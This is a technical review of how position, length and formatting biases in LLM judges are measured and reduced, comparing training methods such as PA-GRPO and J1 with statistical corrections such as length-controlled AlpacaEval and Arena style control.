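Another approach includes wrong answers in the training. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* attributes selection bias to a weak link between letters and options. It introduces point-wise intelligent feedback (PIF), which combines the content of wrong options with all the letters. If the right answer is Paris, the negative examples might include "A. Lyon", "B. Lyon", "C. Lyon" and "D. Lyon". An extra term in the training objective penalises the model for these answers. Because every letter appears among the wrong answers, the model has to use the content to identify the right one.

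Zheng, Yuan and colleagues adapted PIF to judging, and its results varied widely. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's consistency from 25.2% to 84.6% on MT-Bench, but only from 22.6% to 37.1% on PreferenceBench, where accuracy fell from 60.8% to 54.3%.

A developer can also train a model to reproduce the result of averaging over several orders, as Liusie, Fathullah and Gales proposed in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024). A teacher model answers each training question in k orders, and the average probability of each option becomes the target:

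target(o) = (1/k) Σ P_teacher(o | order π).

A student model sees each question in one order and learns to match the teacher's probabilities averaged over several orders. Suppose the teacher gives "Paris" 90%, 70%, 40% and 60% in four rotations. The student then learns to give it 65% in every order. The extra runs are needed only during training, and users need only one run per question. Because the student is trained to match the teacher's average, it learns to choose a wrong option consistently if the average favours that option.

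Guda and colleagues fine-tune a model without a separate teacher or correct answers. Their objective rewards a low score on their permutation bias metric, with the penalty for even probabilities described earlier. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A rank-one addition to a weight matrix W has the form

W + u vᵀ,

where u and v are single columns of numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Guda and colleagues report less bias on several multiple-choice tests and describe the fine-tuning as transferable. But like the averaged targets, their objective can't distinguish a stable right answer from a stable wrong one.

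### Rewarding verdicts that hold in both orders

A widely used method of reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each with a rule, such as 1 for the right letter and 0 for a wrong one. It then calculates each output's advantage, which compares its reward R_i with the group's average R̄ and standard deviation σ:

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ.

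Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of four outputs gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four get the same reward, their advantages are zero and that prompt provides no training signal.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) used GRPO to train judges that reason before giving a verdict. They built 22,000 pairs of answers, most to chat prompts and the rest to mathematics problems. The worse answer in each pair was either a model's response to an altered version of the chat prompt or a wrong solution to the mathematics problem.

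The paper compared three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter judge. The first showed each pair in one random order and rewarded a correct verdict. The second showed each pair in both orders, with the same reward. The third rewarded the judge only if it was correct in both orders. The table gives percentages of pairs on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs with a checkable right answer, and on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. The last row is for a judge trained to score each answer separately, so the final figure in each group shows ties instead of flips.

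| Judge | PPE: right in both, wrong in both, flipped | JudgeBench: right in both, wrong in both, flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2, 25.7, 44.1 | 32.3, 30.3, 37.4 |
| One random order | 38.3, 25.0, 36.7 | 36.6, 30.5, 32.9 |
| Both orders | 39.1, 24.1, 36.8 | 42.0, 30.3, 27.7 |
| Reward only if right in both | 43.9, 27.4, 28.7 | 45.4, 28.6, 26.0 |
| Separate scores | 53.8, 36.8, 9.4 (ties) | 57.7, 34.3, 8.0 (ties) |

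Adding the second order made almost no difference on PPE. The stricter reward cut flips there by 8.1 points; 4.8 points of these became right in both orders and 3.3 became wrong in both. The judge became more consistent but no better at telling which answer was right, with average accuracy over the two orders going from 58.8% to 58.3%. The main 8B judge that Whitehouse and colleagues present has the same scores as the version without the stricter reward.

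The judge that scored answers separately looks much better in this table, partly because a flip counts as a failure even though one of its two verdicts is correct. If each tie counts as half right, its accuracy on PPE is 58.5%, about the same as that of the judges that compared answers. On the human-preference part of PPE, it was right on 54.9% of pairs, compared with 60.3% for the judge trained on both orders. Averaging 32 scores for each answer raised its result to 60.1% but took far more computation.

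Simply randomising the order of the answers during reinforcement learning may also help. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this and reports that its judge is stable when the answers are swapped. In the same tests, another judge's scores on an instruction-following benchmark differed by 46.2 points depending on the order (RRM-7B).

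### How PA-GRPO works

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO treats each order as an unrelated prompt, so a model can earn high rewards in a favourable order without a penalty for contradicting itself in another. They call this "permutation-blindness". They presented their alternative, permutation-aware GRPO (PA-GRPO), at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026.

For each multiple-choice question, the software creates five orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA. The first four put every option in every position once, but they mostly keep A directly before B, B before C and so on. DCBA reverses that sequence. For each pair of answers, the software uses both orders. The model writes eight outputs per order, so a question gets 40 outputs and a pair gets 16. The software then converts each chosen letter back to the content it stood for.

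The reward for one output is

r = r_acc + r_len + r_fmt + λ r_con.

The first term is +1 for the right content and −1 for the wrong content. The next two adjust for length (±0.1) and format (±0.3). The last term rewards agreement and is weighted by λ, which is normally 1.

For judging, the software pairs the first output in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. Both outputs in a pair get r_con = +1 if they choose the same content and −1 if they don't. For multiple choice, the software finds the content chosen most often across all 40 outputs. Outputs that chose it get +1, and the others get −1. If two contents tie, all 40 get −1.

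The other change is to the advantage. PA-GRPO compares each output with all the outputs for that question or pair, whatever their order:

A = (r − μ_G) / (σ_G + ε),

where μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over the whole permutation group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the rewards are nearly identical, the software sets A to zero.

Suppose X is the better of two answers, and a judge gives four verdicts in each order. The judge picks X all four times when X comes first but only once when Y comes first, so it strongly prefers whichever answer comes first. The table leaves out the length and format terms, and its last column shows ordinary GRPO with only the accuracy reward.

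| Verdicts | Choice | r_acc | r_con | Total | PA-GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X first, no. 1 | X | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.44 | 0 |
| X first, nos. 2–4 | X | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Y first, no. 1 | X | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| Y first, nos. 2–4 | Y | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.12 | −0.58 |

With ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from the order with X first, because all four verdicts earned the same reward. PA-GRPO discourages the three wrong verdicts more strongly and favours the two verdicts that agree on X. But the four verdicts with X first are identical, and one of them gets nine times the advantage of the others only because the verdict it was paired with happened to agree, which makes the training signal noisier.

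The final step is the same as in ordinary GRPO. Let ρ be the probability of an output under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. Training maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − η, 1 + η) A] − β KL.

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − η and 1 + η, which removes the incentive for very large changes in one step. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its original version, and β sets the size of the penalty.

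### How much does it add to ordinary training?

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with LoRA. The training examples came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and from MMLU's training questions. The researchers kept only examples on which the Llama model, before LoRA training, changed its answer when the order changed. They tested the models on four judging benchmarks in both orders and on three multiple-choice benchmarks in all 24 orders, and averaged the training results over three runs.

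The table gives the average consistency, in percent, on the four judging benchmarks. It includes CalibraEval and PriDe, which correct the output probabilities, and UniBias, which masks parts of the network.

| Model | Untrained | CalibraEval | PriDe | UniBias | PIF | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 34 | 46 | 53 | 64 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 66 | 67 | 45 | 72 | 77 | 84 |
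| Qwen3-32B | 79 | 79 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 87 | 88 |

Permutation-aware GRPO (PA-GRPO) had the best average for every model, but ordinary GRPO accounted for most of the improvement. For the largest model, PA-GRPO added only about one point over GRPO. On multiple choice, it helped Qwen3-8B most on GPQA, where consistency rose from 63.2% with GRPO to 72.4% with PA-GRPO, and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 42.3%.

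The results for Llama on MT-Bench show how the parts contribute. Consistent accuracy here means the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct verdict | 59.6 | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 68.7 | 68.2 | 58.0 |
| GRPO | 75.7 | 80.6 | 65.4 |
| GRPO with agreement reward | 75.2 | 83.1 | 66.5 |
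| GRPO with group-wide advantage | 76.6 | 84.2 | 67.8 |
| PA-GRPO, direct verdict | 75.1 | 85.5 | 69.3 |
| PA-GRPO, reasoning first | 77.6 | 88.0 | 71.7 |

PriDe reached a consistency of 46.2% on the same test. Comparing 25.2% with 88.0% overstates the effect of training, because the untrained model answered directly and the trained one reasoned first. Reasoning alone raised the untrained model's consistency to 68.2%. Ordinary GRPO then added 12.4 points, and the two permutation-aware parts added another 7.4. The trained model still reached 85.5% when it gave its verdict directly, so a developer could skip the long chain of thought and lose only 2.5 points.

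The gain also held with a reworded prompt. The unevenness of Llama's recall on MT-Bench (RStd) was 0.364 before training. After training, it was 0.019 with the usual prompt and 0.025 with the reworded one. The new prompt told the judge to ignore order and labels, but similar instructions had little effect on the untrained judges described earlier.

A more consistent method was sometimes less accurate. PA-GRPO's accuracy was below the best baseline's in 7 of 21 comparisons. On RewardBench, Qwen3-8B scored 84.4% with PA-GRPO and 86.8% with ordinary GRPO. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-32B scored 59.4% with PA-GRPO, 61.4% with GRPO and 62.2% with PIF.

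### Conflicting evidence on the group-wide advantage

Xu and colleagues tried a similar group-wide advantage a year earlier and found that it hardly worked on its own. Their method, EIS-GRPO, adds two advantages. One compares an output with all the outputs for the pair, as in PA-GRPO, and the other compares it only with outputs in the same order. The method has no separate reward for agreement. They trained CompassJudger-7B on about 10,000 pairs, with 16 outputs per order, and tested it on JudgeBench and on 1,483 reasoning pairs of their own. Each table cell gives consistent accuracy, then consistency.

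| Training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1, 68.9 | 37.7, 68.6 |
| GRPO, each pair in one order, balanced | 52.0, 73.4 | 41.3, 75.5 |
| GRPO, both orders, twice the training time | 51.7, 77.7 | 42.0, 78.0 |
| Group-wide advantage only | 49.1, 69.4 | 38.0, 68.6 |
| Both advantages (EIS-GRPO) | 56.9, 81.1 | 45.0, 80.5 |

They explain the failure with an example. In an easy order, 12 outputs earn a reward of 1.5 and 4 earn 1.0. In a hard order, 4 outputs earn 1.0 and 12 earn nothing. The outputs that earn 1.0 in the hard order have an advantage of 1.73 when they are compared only with other outputs in that order. When they are compared with all 32 outputs, their advantage is only 0.29, the same as that of the worst outputs in the easy order, so training does little to reinforce them.

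This explanation is incomplete because the wrong outputs in the hard order also get a stronger push down, from −0.58 to −1.23. The gap between the better and worse outputs in that order shrinks from 2.31 to 1.52, much less than the first comparison suggests. Within one order, changing the average that GRPO subtracts shifts every output's advantage by the same amount. These equal shifts cancel out on average because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one.

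For the same reason, a group-wide advantage does little to directly reward a model for choosing the same answer in every order. It mainly changes how much weight each order gets and how noisy the updates are, and both effects could depend on the data and the number of outputs. In the PA-GRPO experiments, adding it to GRPO raised Llama's consistency by 3.6 points on MT-Bench but lowered it by 0.7 points on JudgeBench. The two papers used different models, training data and rewards, so their results don't show whether a group-wide advantage helps in general.

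*Towards Order Fairness* combines two advantages in training. The first compares each output with the average for the same question across different orders. The second compares that question's whole group of outputs with those for other questions in the batch, and favours groups with stable answers.

### How much of the gain comes from readable answers?

The untrained Llama model scored only 35.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, well below the 50% that a judge gets by always picking "A". A judge could score below 50% by systematically preferring worse answers, or by writing verdicts that the software couldn't read and therefore counted as wrong.

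The second explanation is plausible because the same untrained model did much better in another study. On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues measured its accuracy at 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other, or about 55% on average. In the PA-GRPO study, its accuracy was only 39.0%, even with reasoning. The studies used different prompts and may have used different parts of the benchmark, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

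PA-GRPO rewards correct formatting, so some of the improvement over the untrained model may come from learning to write readable verdicts. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues do not report how many outputs were unreadable before or after training, so the size of this effect is unknown. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is more reliable because both methods used the same format reward.

Llama's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 48.2% with GRPO to 57.1% with PA-GRPO, which is odd because neither permutation-aware part changed it by much more than a percentage point on its own. If all verdicts were readable, the reported consistency and consistent accuracy would also imply a smaller rise, from 50.2% to 53.3%.

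### When agreement rewards errors

A reward for agreement can counteract the reward for being right. In PA-GRPO, an output receives the following total rewards for different values of λ, ignoring length and format. An output "agrees" if it matches its partner (in judging tasks) or the most common answer (in multiple choice).

| Output | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and agrees | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
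| Right but disagrees | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong but agrees | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and disagrees | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

At the default setting, a wrong answer that agrees earns as much as a right one that disagrees. At λ = 2, it earns more. For a judge, the effect depends on how often it is right in the other order. If that share is p, a right verdict earns more than a wrong one by, on average,

2[1 + λ(2p − 1)].

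With λ = 1, this difference equals 4p. If the judge is always wrong in the other order, p is zero, and training gives it no incentive to be right in this order. With λ = 2, the difference is negative when p is below 25%, so training pushes the judge towards the same wrong verdict in both orders. J1's stricter reward has a similar weakness, because a correct verdict in one order earns nothing if the verdict in the other order is wrong.

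Raising λ, which sets the strength of the agreement reward, from 1 to 2 lowered several of Llama's scores. On MT-Bench, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.5%, though consistency rose slightly, from 88.0% to 88.6%. On TinyMMLU, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 66.4% and consistency from 81.9% to 80.1%.

At the default setting, some of the added consistency came from repeated errors, where the model gives the same wrong verdict in both orders. On RewardBench, PA-GRPO raised Llama's consistency by 5.8 points over ordinary GRPO, from 76.9% to 82.7%. The share of pairs with the right verdict in both orders rose by only 0.8 points, so the share with repeated errors rose by 5.0 points, from 15.4% to 20.4%. On PreferenceBench, consistency rose by 2.1 points and repeated errors fell by 1.4 points.

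Without any reward for correctness, the problem would be worse. A judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict in every order and earn the full reward. If a model already leans towards a wrong answer in most orders, the easiest way to become more consistent is to choose that answer in the remaining orders too. This is the main risk of training on consistency without correct answers, and a test that measures only consistency would count the result as an improvement.

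### What the training costs and where it stops working

Using more orders in training brought little benefit. Training with all 24 orders instead of five took nearly five times the computation and raised the accuracy of Llama's majority vote on TinyMMLU from 75.0% to 77.0%, a difference of two questions out of 100.

Specialised training can also make a judge worse at other tasks. After Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B on reasoning questions, its score fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open-ended questions. Its score on summaries rose from 64.2% to 66.9%. A judge trained from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all three.

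The invariance that PA-GRPO teaches is also narrower than the name suggests, because an option's letter and position always changed together during training. As described earlier, the trained Llama model was less consistent on PreferenceBench when only one of them changed. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also found that accuracy can fall. The table gives accuracy, then consistency.

| Benchmark | Both change | Only labels change | Only order changes |
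|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceBench | 86.2, 87.2 | 74.9, 62.8 | 74.2, 66.9 |
| MT-Bench | 77.6, 88.0 | 76.7, 92.2 | 77.4, 85.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.3, 92.9 | 80.7, 95.6 | 80.9, 91.9 |
| GPQA | 32.1, 57.2 | 22.0, 67.2 | 27.9, 65.0 |

On ARC-Challenge, the model remained consistent but lost more than eight points of accuracy. On GPQA, changing only the labels made the model more consistent but lowered its accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have learned to answer "A" for the first option and "B" for the second, and so given the wrong letter when the list no longer began with A. The paper gives no results for the untrained model in these two tests, so that model may have had the same difficulty. Developers who expect unusual labels, or options that keep their letters when they move, should include those changes in the training and test them separately.

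## How are length and formatting biases measured and corrected?

Length and formatting biases are harder to deal with than position bias because length and formatting can affect how good an answer is. A longer answer may include a step that the shorter one leaves out, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, so a judge that prefers such answers may be right. In a fair comparison, the order of two answers carries no information about which one is better, so any effect of order is an error. Showing the answers in both orders doesn't remove a preference for length or formatting.

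A tester therefore has to measure how much of the preference remains when the content stays the same. The tester can write pairs of answers that differ only in length or formatting, or collect ordinary verdicts and estimate the effect of length with a statistical model.

### Pairs with the same content

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, wrote such pairs and used them to test five judges. Soumik, an independent researcher, ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so the results describe older models. The pairs cover mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following:

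- In 50 padded pairs, one answer averages 64 words and the other 178. The longer one elaborates without adding new facts.
- In 50 formatted pairs, the same content appears once in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold text, and once in plain prose. The judge sees each pair in both orders.
- In 25 truncated pairs, one answer is complete and the other is a copy cut to about 40% of its length.
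- In 50 identical pairs, both answers are the same text.

The correct verdict is a tie for all pairs except the truncated ones. The bias score is the signed score defined earlier, and positive values indicate a preference for the longer, formatted or first answer.

A judge that favors length and a judge that evaluates content should both choose the complete answers, but only the judge that favors length should also favor the padded ones.

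| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter, padded pairs | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

When the answers were identical, no judge favored a position by more than 0.04. But this kind of test can miss position bias. When Soumik counted conflicting verdicts on 400 real pairs as ties, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21%. Other tests from 2026, covered in the next section, find large position effects when the answers differ.

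The length scores are less certain than the formatting scores. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one across the 50 pairs, which could be chance. In 16 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik corrected an earlier analysis by scoring these pairs by their actual lengths, but the paper still lists a preference for short answers in all the judges among its main claims.

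Length bias also depends on the kind of padding. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested GPT-4o-mini on pairs of equally good answers. The model chose the answer with added elaboration every time, but marked answers down when the padding was obvious filler. A test with only one kind of padding could therefore miss a preference for answers that merely sound more substantial.

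The preference for markdown was strongest in technical answers. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose markdown. In creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose, with a score of −0.45. Headings and code blocks may make technical answers easier to read, so some of the preference could be reasonable.

To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce, so they had no strong shared preference. Llama's 73% understates its preference, because it rated about a quarter of the pairs as ties, which the people never did, and chose markdown on 22 of the other 23.

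Two people are too few to measure human taste precisely, and one of them designed the study. But the gap for the Gemini models is much larger than the study's margin of error, roughly 13 points.

### Do prompts and swaps help?

Soumik compared nine strategies, including the plain prompt. The next table covers the five in the main results. One of them, swap-and-tie, runs each comparison in both orders and counts conflicting verdicts as ties. The rubric has the judge score five criteria, and the reasoning prompt has it write a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined strategy adds the rubric and the reasoning prompt to swap-and-tie.

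Each cell gives the percentage of verdicts that match the human label, first for 400 pairs from MT-Bench and then for 200 pairs from LLMBar. In the LLMBar pairs, one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap-and-tie | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0, 83.5 | 66.7, 76.0 | 66.0, 84.0 | 66.2, 83.5 | 65.5, 76.5 |
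| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0, 74.0 | 58.8, 70.0 | 60.0, 74.0 | 65.2, 87.0 | 69.5, 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0, 73.4 | 66.5, 62.3 | 64.0, 71.9 | 65.4, 76.4 | 65.7, 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0, 66.5 | 68.0, 60.0 | 67.2, 58.5 | 66.0, 70.5 | 69.5, 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5, 80.0 | 68.2, 78.5 | 65.5, 82.0 | 65.5, 83.0 | 71.0, 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. The paper reports in some places that two improvements remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons, and in others that three do, because the number depends on the test. In a regression that includes all the strategies, the combined strategy is significant for Claude and Flash, and reasoning is significant for Claude. In McNemar's test, which uses only pairs where one strategy was right and the other wrong, reasoning for Claude has a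 p-value of 0.004, slightly above the threshold of about 0.003.

Some of the gain from swap-and-tie comes from how the test counts ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, and a judge got credit for those pairs only if it also declared a tie. With the plain prompt, every judge except Claude declared a tie on only 3% to 4% of pairs, so turning conflicting verdicts into ties could raise a judge's score even if it judged the answers no better.

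Every pair in LLMBar has a better answer, so a tie always counts as an error. Swap-and-tie lowered agreement on LLMBar for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The paper's text reports a loss of 4 to 13 points, but the 13-point drop in its table is for Llama under the combined strategy.

The gains on MT-Bench didn't come from a weaker preference for length. Under the combined strategy, four of the five judges leaned more towards longer answers on the padded pairs than with the plain prompt. Flash's score rose from +0.24 to +0.36 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. Reasoning reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. But it also moved four judges towards longer answers, Llama only slightly. No strategy reduced the length preference in every judge.

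Soumik recommends putting both answers in the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Removing the formatting is more reliable, since headings that have been removed can't affect the judgment. But it removes formatting that helps the reader, and it doesn't correct for differences in length.

The paper's main result is that Flash with the combined strategy scored higher than the more expensive judges, at about $0.001 per comparison instead of $0.015 for Claude. It led Claude by 1.5 points, but each score has a margin of error of about five points. The data support using the cheaper judge but don't show that it is more accurate.

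### Estimating the effect of length

A tester can correct for length bias after the judge has given its verdicts by adjusting the score calculated from them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The benchmark randomises the order of the answers, but its original version did not adjust for length. GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so it scored 50.0% against itself. Its score rose to 64.3% when the researchers told it to give as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

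They fit a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x:

P(m wins) = σ[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x ],

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in quality between the two models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The third term allows for instructions that the baseline handles unusually well or badly.

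The length term is a nuisance term, estimated only so that it can be removed. After fitting the regression, the tester sets this term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates what the model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a model's quality term is −0.4 and φ is 1. Its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on 80% of instructions and the same length on the rest. If we leave out the instruction term, the model wins σ(−0.4 + 0.76) = 59% of the first group and σ(−0.4) = 40% of the second. Its raw win rate is 55%, so it seems better than the baseline. Setting the length term to zero lowers its win rate to 40%.

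The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate through length. When the researchers asked the baseline model for shorter or longer answers, its corrected score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. An older GPT-4 version that wrote short answers rose 20 places in the ranking, while several models with long answers fell eight. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but that comparison used only 38 models, and with a p-value of 0.07, the increase could be due to chance.

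A developer could still exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

The method corrects a model's total score but leaves the judge's individual verdicts unchanged. Its corrected probability depends on which model answered and which instruction it received, not on what the answer contains. The method can therefore improve a ranking, but it can't identify which wins came from padding. A developer would need to know that before using the verdicts as training data.

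### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena compares many models with one another, so its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each model a score s and assumes that the probability of model i beating model j is σ(s_i − s_j). Style control adds terms for the style of the two answers:

P(i beats j) = σ[ s_i − s_j + Σ β_k (z_ik − z_jk) ],

where z_ik is the amount of style feature k in model i's answer and β_k is the effect of that feature on the vote. The ranking then uses only the scores s.

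LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to control for style using four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS ran the leaderboard and wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Controlling for style changed the ranking noticeably. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

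Because the votes come from people, the style terms reflect what users like rather than a fault in an automatic judge. Whether to remove their effect depends on what the leaderboard should measure. Someone choosing a chatbot for customers may prefer the uncorrected ranking, since those customers may like the same style as the voters.

Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, also warns that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may correlate with better answers, in which case the correction would remove some credit for quality. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the ranking code and part of the data are public, so outsiders can try other sets of style features.

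### When longer answers really are better

In the worked example, the model won 59% of comparisons when its answers were longer and 40% when they were the same length. A judge that favors padding would produce this pattern, but so would a fair judge if the model wrote longer answers to instructions where it could provide more useful content. The regression would lower the win rate from 55% to 40% in both cases. In the second case, the raw win rate would be right and the corrected one too low.

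The regression also needs answers of different lengths from each model. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, it is hard to separate the model's quality from the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this, and suggests prompting such a model to write some shorter or longer answers.

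The problem is worse when a tester ranks individual answers instead of models. Xu and colleagues studied a Bradley–Terry model in which every answer has its own quality θ and a fixed length x, and the judge's preference for length has strength c. For any number δ, the changes

θ′ = θ + δx and c′ = c − δ

leave every predicted verdict exactly the same. Suppose a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The long answer may be better by 1 with no length bias, equally good with a bias of 1, or worse by 1 with a bias of 2. The verdicts fit all of these equally well. On 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about c, and increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold didn't change that.

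AlpacaEval can estimate a length effect because it gives each model a single quality score for 805 answers of different lengths. The estimate assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

Software can still produce a value for c when the data can't determine it, because a Bayesian model starts from assumptions about likely values. When the assumption about c is weak, the estimate is approximately

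c ≈ Cov(apparent quality, x) / Var(x).

The correction then treats all of the relationship between length and apparent quality as bias, even if longer answers really are better. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction helped when the correlation between true quality and length was low and did harm when it was high. It began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

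In real tests, the correction improved some judges' rankings on one benchmark and worsened rankings on two other datasets. Xu and colleagues built the benchmark so that elaboration had nothing to do with quality, and measured how many of the five best answers a judge ranked in its top five. The correction raised this share from 50% to 82% for Llama-3.1-8B and by at least 20 percentage points for four other judges, though only two of the five gains had enough data for a significance test. Most of the stronger judges already found all five answers without it. On the other two datasets, where longer answers tended to be better, the correction lowered the share of top answers found from 52% to 43% (SummEval) and from 58% to 52% (Nectar).

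A tester who knows the correct verdicts can also fit a correction that changes individual verdicts. On one subset of LLMBar, such a correction raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. But the longer answer was better in only 13% of those pairs, so always picking the shorter answer would have scored about 87%. The correction may reflect how this subset was built, and it could make verdicts worse on a test where longer answers tend to be better.

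One of two safeguards that Xu and colleagues propose is to collect a small set of trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per setting. It was also cautious. Even with 40 trusted verdicts, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was unrelated to quality.

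The second safeguard is to write the same content in a short and a long version and give both the same quality score. When the judge compares the two versions, quality cancels out and only the effects of length and order remain. This adds the controlled pairs from the start of the section to the ranking model. Of the changes to the comparisons that were studied, only this one let the data determine c.

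### Correcting a ranking for order

An order effect is easier to estimate because, unlike an answer's length, its position can change. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add an order term for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + a b,

where a is +1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b is the judge's preference for the first answer. If the log-odds of i winning are 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the difference in scores is 1.0 and b is 0.5.

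A tester can estimate a judge's position bias without showing it every pair in both orders. Suppose the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, often enough to estimate the log-odds for each pair. Adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves three times the bias toward the first slot. But if the tested models always come first and the same baseline always comes second, a preference for the first slot has the same effect on the results as a weak baseline, and more data won't separate the two.

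Averaging a judge's win rates over the two orders is simpler, but it can distort the distances between models. Suppose X is better than Y by 1, Y is better than Z by 1, and b is 2. The averaged win rates give log-odds of 0.45 for both X against Y and Y against Z, and 1.05 for X against Z. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three, because the first two would have to add up to the third, and they add up to 0.90.

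Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every pair in both orders. To test the order term, they kept a subset of verdicts from five order-sensitive judges in which only 5% of the pairs were swapped. A ranking that pooled these verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while rankings with the order term stayed stable. Like PriDe's global prior, the term can't describe a preference that changes from question to question.

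DIAL also uses a small number of human votes to bring the judges' ranking closer to people's preferences. In its simplest form, it multiplies the judges' shared scores by a single number, which can stretch or compress the gaps between models but can't change their order except by reversing it completely. If all the judges overrate long answers, the ranking will favor them too. An adaptive version uses the human votes to change the shared scores themselves. On Chatbot Arena, with only 2,000 verdicts from judges, the simple version hardly improved with more human votes, but the adaptive version did improve.

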